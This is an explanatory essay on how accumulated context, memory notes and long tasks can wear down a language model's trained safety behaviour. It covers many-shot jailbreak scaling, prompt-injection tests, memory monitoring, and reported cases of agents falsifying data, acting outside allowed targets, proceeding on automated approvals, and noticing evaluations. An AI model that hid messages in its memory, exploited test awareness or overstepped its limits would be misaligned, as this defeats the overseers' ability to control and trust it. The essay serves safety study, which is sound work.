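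Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* adds a reason why a harmful value might spread even if it were rare at first. Unlike most values, a desire for long-term influence gives an agent a reason to write about its values for its successors, so its notes may make up a growing share of the shared memory. For example, an agent that occasionally objects to how its developer treats AI systems might sometimes leave a persuasive note about this. Later copies could read the note, agree with it and leave more. Redwood Research calls the risk speculative and says that no clear example exists.

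### Reading, editing and resetting memory

The main reply to Herd is that memory is much easier to control than weights. Developers can keep it in plain text, search it for worrying entries and delete them. They can divide it among several agents so that one bad idea does not reach them all. As a last resort, they can erase it and restore the agent to the state in which they tested it. Parents and employers have no comparable power over a person changed by experience.

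This reply is strong for current systems that save text. In the comments on Herd's essay, the writer Gwern Branwen noted that ChatGPT either recalled something from another session or did not recall it at all. This suggested that the system was retrieving text and summaries rather than adjusting the model's weights for each user. If so, removing the text removes its influence.

Checking or erasing an agent's memory is difficult in practice, however. After months of work, the memory may be too large for people to read, and the agent could hide a message in entries that look innocent. Memory stored as numbers might work better than text, but people couldn't read it. Erasing everything also destroys the knowledge that made the agent useful, so a company would be reluctant to do it on suspicion alone. Deleting only some entries preserves more of that knowledge, but the experiment with the restored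 description shows that a change may remain after its visible source is removed.

Redwood Research recommends having a second copy of the model, without the memory, monitor the first. The second copy still has its original dispositions and has not read whatever persuaded the first. But it also lacks the working agent's background, so it may miss a harmful action or object to a sensible one. Asking the agent itself to report bad ideas in its memory could work early on, but would fail once the agent had come to agree with them.

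Testing before release cannot fully replace this monitoring. A developer can fill an agent's memory with invented notes, but may not be able to reproduce the long series of events that determines which notes remain.

### When a shift ends

A shift that depends only on text in the context should end with the session, so Grok's conservative answers would presumably not appear in a new session without the book. Geng and colleagues measured positions immediately after each task and leave open how long the shifts last or whether later reading would reverse them. In a long session, whether a shift lasts may depend on what the system keeps when it shortens the history. A summary containing "the evidence favours stricter border controls" could preserve the conclusion after the text that prompted it is removed.

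Saved notes extend a shift in an agent's behaviour across sessions, for as long as the system retrieves them. The agent might behave normally in a hundred tests and badly on the one task that retrieves a particular note. Deleting that note should still remove its influence, provided the agent has not copied the contents into a summary, a program or its description of itself.

Training can make a change more lasting, since the behaviour no longer needs any text to trigger it. Shao and colleagues examined models that generated their own programming tasks and then trained on them. Safety declined in every model they tested, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. When they followed the process over time, the decline was gradual, unlike the sudden drop they saw with memory. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from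 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

The result shows that training a model on its own harmless-looking output can weaken its safety training. It does not show that a shift caused by context passes into the weights, because those models were not trained on an agent's accumulated memories. A developer who trains an agent on records of its recent work would take a similar risk, and if those records already reflected a shift, deleting the notes afterwards would no longer undo it.

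## Are more capable models easier or harder to move by context?

A model that learns quickly from examples should need fewer of them to pick up bad behaviour. Developers want models to learn quickly from a client's documents or a user's corrections, so they may be strengthening the ability that many-shot jailbreaking exploits. However, a more capable model may also be better at recognising manipulative text, and so give it less weight.

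More capable models could be both easier and harder to move by context. Experiments on model size mostly support the view that larger models learn faster from context, while tests of recent models mostly show greater resistance to it, but the two groups of studies use different kinds of context.

### Larger models learn faster from examples

In the swapped-label tests by Wei and colleagues, the large models followed the examples and the small ones mostly did not, although a larger model has learned the ordinary meaning of "positive" better and might be expected to hold to it more firmly. Size alone was not enough, since the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, fell only to about chance.

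Replacing the labels with *foo* and *bar* greatly reduced the accuracy of small models but only slightly reduced that of large ones. On a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM scored about chance with 8 or 62 billion parameters, but well above chance with 540 billion. The three versions had the same training data, so size is the likely cause.

Newer models show a similar pattern. In the Qwen3 models that Gao and Gao measured, going from 0.6 to 8 billion weights multiplied the influence of the words' meaning by about 2.6 and the influence of the examples by about 3.6. The larger model had a stronger prior but still followed the swapped labels more. Larger models also tend to react more to noise in the context, a drawback studied in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024). The analysis is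 mathematical and uses simplified cases, so it does not show how safety training would change the effect.

Anil and colleagues tested how model size affects many-shot jailbreaking by comparing five models from the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning. The larger models generally needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of harmful behaviour, and on many tasks they had larger exponents in the power law.

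A short test could miss this difference. Suppose a small model has an intercept C of 7 and an exponent of 0.5, so its probability of misbehaving reaches about one half after 100 examples. A larger model with a C of 14 would be about a thousand times less likely to misbehave after one example, but with an exponent of 0.7 it would reach one half after 72 examples.

The comparison within one family avoids many differences between developers. But these models date from 2023, and their training did not include the varied many-shot examples that later flattened the curve for a small Llama model. The result shows what happened when developers made models larger with the training methods of that time.

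### More training to suppress a behaviour

Arora and colleagues found a different effect of size in small networks of 8 to 114 million weights. Larger networks needed more fine-tuning before their prior jumped towards the favoured source. If this also holds for full-sized models, a given amount of safety training would lower the prior for bad behaviour less in larger models.

But these larger networks were hardly more capable. Arora and colleagues pretrained every network with about the same amount of computing power, so the larger ones made fewer passes through the data. Among the networks deep enough to learn from examples, the error on new text ranged only from 1.341 to 1.330. The experiment is therefore a much better test of size than of capability.

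Arora and colleagues also tested real models with up to 405 billion weights, but they compared a base model with its post-trained version only at 8 billion. A comparison at one size cannot show whether larger real models need more safety training.

### Instruction training had two effects

Wei and colleagues' comparison of PaLM with Flan-PaLM complicates the view that training sets only a starting probability. Instruction training made the models less likely to follow swapped labels, which a stronger prior for the ordinary meanings could explain. But it also made them better at learning the labels *foo* and *bar*. The smallest Flan-PaLM outperformed the PaLM model of the same size by 9.6% on this task and almost matched one with nearly eight times as many weights.

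Because *foo* and *bar* have no ordinary meaning to rely on, the improvement suggests that instruction training also made the models better at learning from examples. Wei and colleagues concluded that the training strengthened both this learning and the reliance on prior meanings, but the latter more.

A defender of the prior-only view could reply that instruction training strengthened two priors. The training data included prompts with worked examples, so the models may have learned to expect that such examples define the task, which would help with *foo* and *bar*. A still stronger expectation that labels mean what they say would hinder the swap. This is possible, but it makes the view harder to distinguish from the second one. A prior about whether to follow examples affects how a model responds to every set of examples, and the second view also says that training can change this response.

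How easily context moves a model depends on its training as well as its size. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* reports that training with arbitrary labels made models of every tested size much better at following swapped labels in the prompt than instruction training did. A developer can therefore make a model of a given size more or less likely to follow such labels.

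### Jailbreaks across generations

Recent models often resist attacks that defeated their predecessors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, gives results for five models on the same fixed set of jailbreak prompts. GPT-6 Astra is the most capable, GPT-6 Sol is a cheaper alternative, and GPT-6 Luna is the fastest and cheapest of the new family. The table shows the percentage of attacks that each model refused:

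| Subject of the attack | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5 | 5.8 | 73.8 | 85.8 | 97.3 |
| Violence, severe | 38.0 | 48.3 | 89.3 | 90.5 | 98.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0 | 59.0 | 87.5 | 79.8 | 91.5 |

Greater capability probably does not explain most of the change. GPT-6 Luna scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all of OpenAI's tests for a high level of biological capability, yet it refused far more of the biology attacks. OpenAI attributes the change to new robustness training. Within the GPT-6 family, the most capable model did best in all three subjects, but Luna did better than GPT-6 Sol in cybersecurity. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's high scores may come from refusing too much.

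The comparison also exaggerates the gap between generations. OpenAI instructed other models to write prompts that would defeat earlier GPT models, so those earlier models were expected to score low. However, half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so Astra's score is better evidence that its resistance generalises.

These figures measure the model's own refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes two further layers of protection: classifiers that check for harmful content, and later detection and disruption of misuse. OpenAI switched off its production safeguards for the jailbreak tests. The security company Gray Swan used a version of Astra with safeguards enabled when it tested resistance to instructions hidden in files and web pages. The estimated chance of at least one successful attack in 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0%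 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The safeguards may account for some of that improvement.

A second jailbreak test used attackers that adjusted their approach over several turns. A model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of the attacker's allowed attempts. Astra improved on earlier models here too, against attackers quite different from those in its training. However, this test varies the number of attempts, not the length of the context or the number of examples, so it cannot show whether Astra has a smaller exponent than earlier models or only a higher intercept.

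OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol "including across longer trajectories". It gives no figures by trajectory length, so it does not show how Astra would behave after 10,000 examples or a million tokens.

### Long conversations

OpenAI also tests models in long simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The users are realistic but adversarial and react to what the model writes. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three subjects, while GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna showed no significant change from their predecessors. The newer generation therefore did not become more resistant in every respect.

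The score is the percentage of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies, so it can hide a decline during the conversation. A model that wrote 95 safe messages and then five unsafe ones would score 95%, as would a model that wrote five unsafe messages at scattered points and returned to safe ones after each. Only the first pattern suggests that the conversation had weakened the model's trained behaviour. Reporting the rate at each turn would distinguish the two.

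Anthropic reports smaller changes between generations. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model behaved similarly to Opus 4.8 over several turns, but gave fewer failed and borderline answers in a new test about elections. Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 5 comparable overall to Sonnet 4.6, but better at raising concerns early in a conversation. Raising concerns early could matter if a model's first replies influence its later ones.

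Opus 5 also handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's own website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the developer API with no system prompt. This is a benefit of the model's responsiveness to context, and operators lose it if they leave out those instructions.

### Agents and the text they meet

Agent tests are more relevant to the worry about accumulated context. In one OpenAI test, an agent doing a web task could find a message board filled with instructions to act improperly, such as by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed those instructions in 52% of samples and Astra in none. GPT-6 Sol, from the same generation as Astra, carried out the unauthorised action in 11% of the samples in which it found the board.

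OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol write a new last turn. A monitor flagged serious misconduct, such as deleting data without approval, in 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Because both models received the same history, this is a fair test of how they respond to an existing context. But each model wrote only one turn per task, so the test cannot show whether small errors would have grown over a whole task.

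Outside evaluators report less reassuring results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. When its instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra acted against targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 samples (12%). A more explicit ban, which was a small change to the context, reduced this to 2 of 500 (0.4%).

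Astra often asked the user for permission for certain actions, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of these cases, it had identified the messages as automated in its reasoning. The system card gives AISI's results only for Astra, so we can't tell from them whether it behaved better or worse than earlier models.

### Recognising manipulation and recognising a test

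People hope capable models will resist manipulation because they can work out what a context is for. The same ability helps them notice when they are being tested. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness that it might be in an evaluation 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still had an advantage after excluding tasks where either model showed this awareness, but a model may notice a test without writing that down.

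Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting. In one of Apollo's tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that low rates like Astra's are not substantial evidence about alignment, both because of this awareness and because Apollo had little time for testing.

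Suspecting that its surroundings are simulated can also weaken a model's restraint. In AISI's exercises, Astra often considered this possibility and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. The results would be less alarming if Astra attacked only when it had correctly worked out that nothing was real, but AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their limits. A capable model might therefore be hard to persuade that a crime is acceptable, but easier to persuade that it is in an exercise.

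### Longer tasks give more chances to fail

More capable agents also work for longer. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra searched a widely used browser for unknown security flaws and produced a working attack after 29 hours, with minimal human interaction. Even if each new model is harder to move with a given amount of text, it may read so much more text that it is more likely to be moved overall.

The following figures are illustrative and based on the assumption that the context has the same independent chance of overriding a trained disposition in each stretch of 10,000 tokens.

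| Model and task | Chance of failure per 10,000 tokens | Tokens in the task | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, short task | 1% | 50,000 | 4.9% |
| Newer model, short task | 0.1% | 50,000 | 0.5% |
| Newer model, long task | 0.1% | 2 million | 18% |

The newer model is a tenth as likely to fail on each token, but its task is forty times longer, so it is almost four times as likely to fail before finishing. This calculation counts a brief lapse as a failure even if the model corrects it. The actual harm also depends on whether the model recovers and whether a monitor stops it in time.

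Assuming a constant risk may be too optimistic, because the risk could rise during a task if notes, mistakes and persuasive text accumulate. Suppose a third model has a 0.001% chance of failure in its first 10,000 tokens, and this rises by 0.001 percentage points with each further 10,000-token stretch. By the end of a two-million-token task, the risk per stretch is still only 0.2%, but the chance of at least one failure during the task is again about 18%.

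On the short task, this third model would fail about once in 6,700 runs, and the newer model in the table about once in 200. A developer who tested only 50,000-token contexts would judge the third model more than thirty times safer, although the two are equally likely to fail on the long task. The developer would have to test much longer contexts and report failures by length to tell the two models apart.
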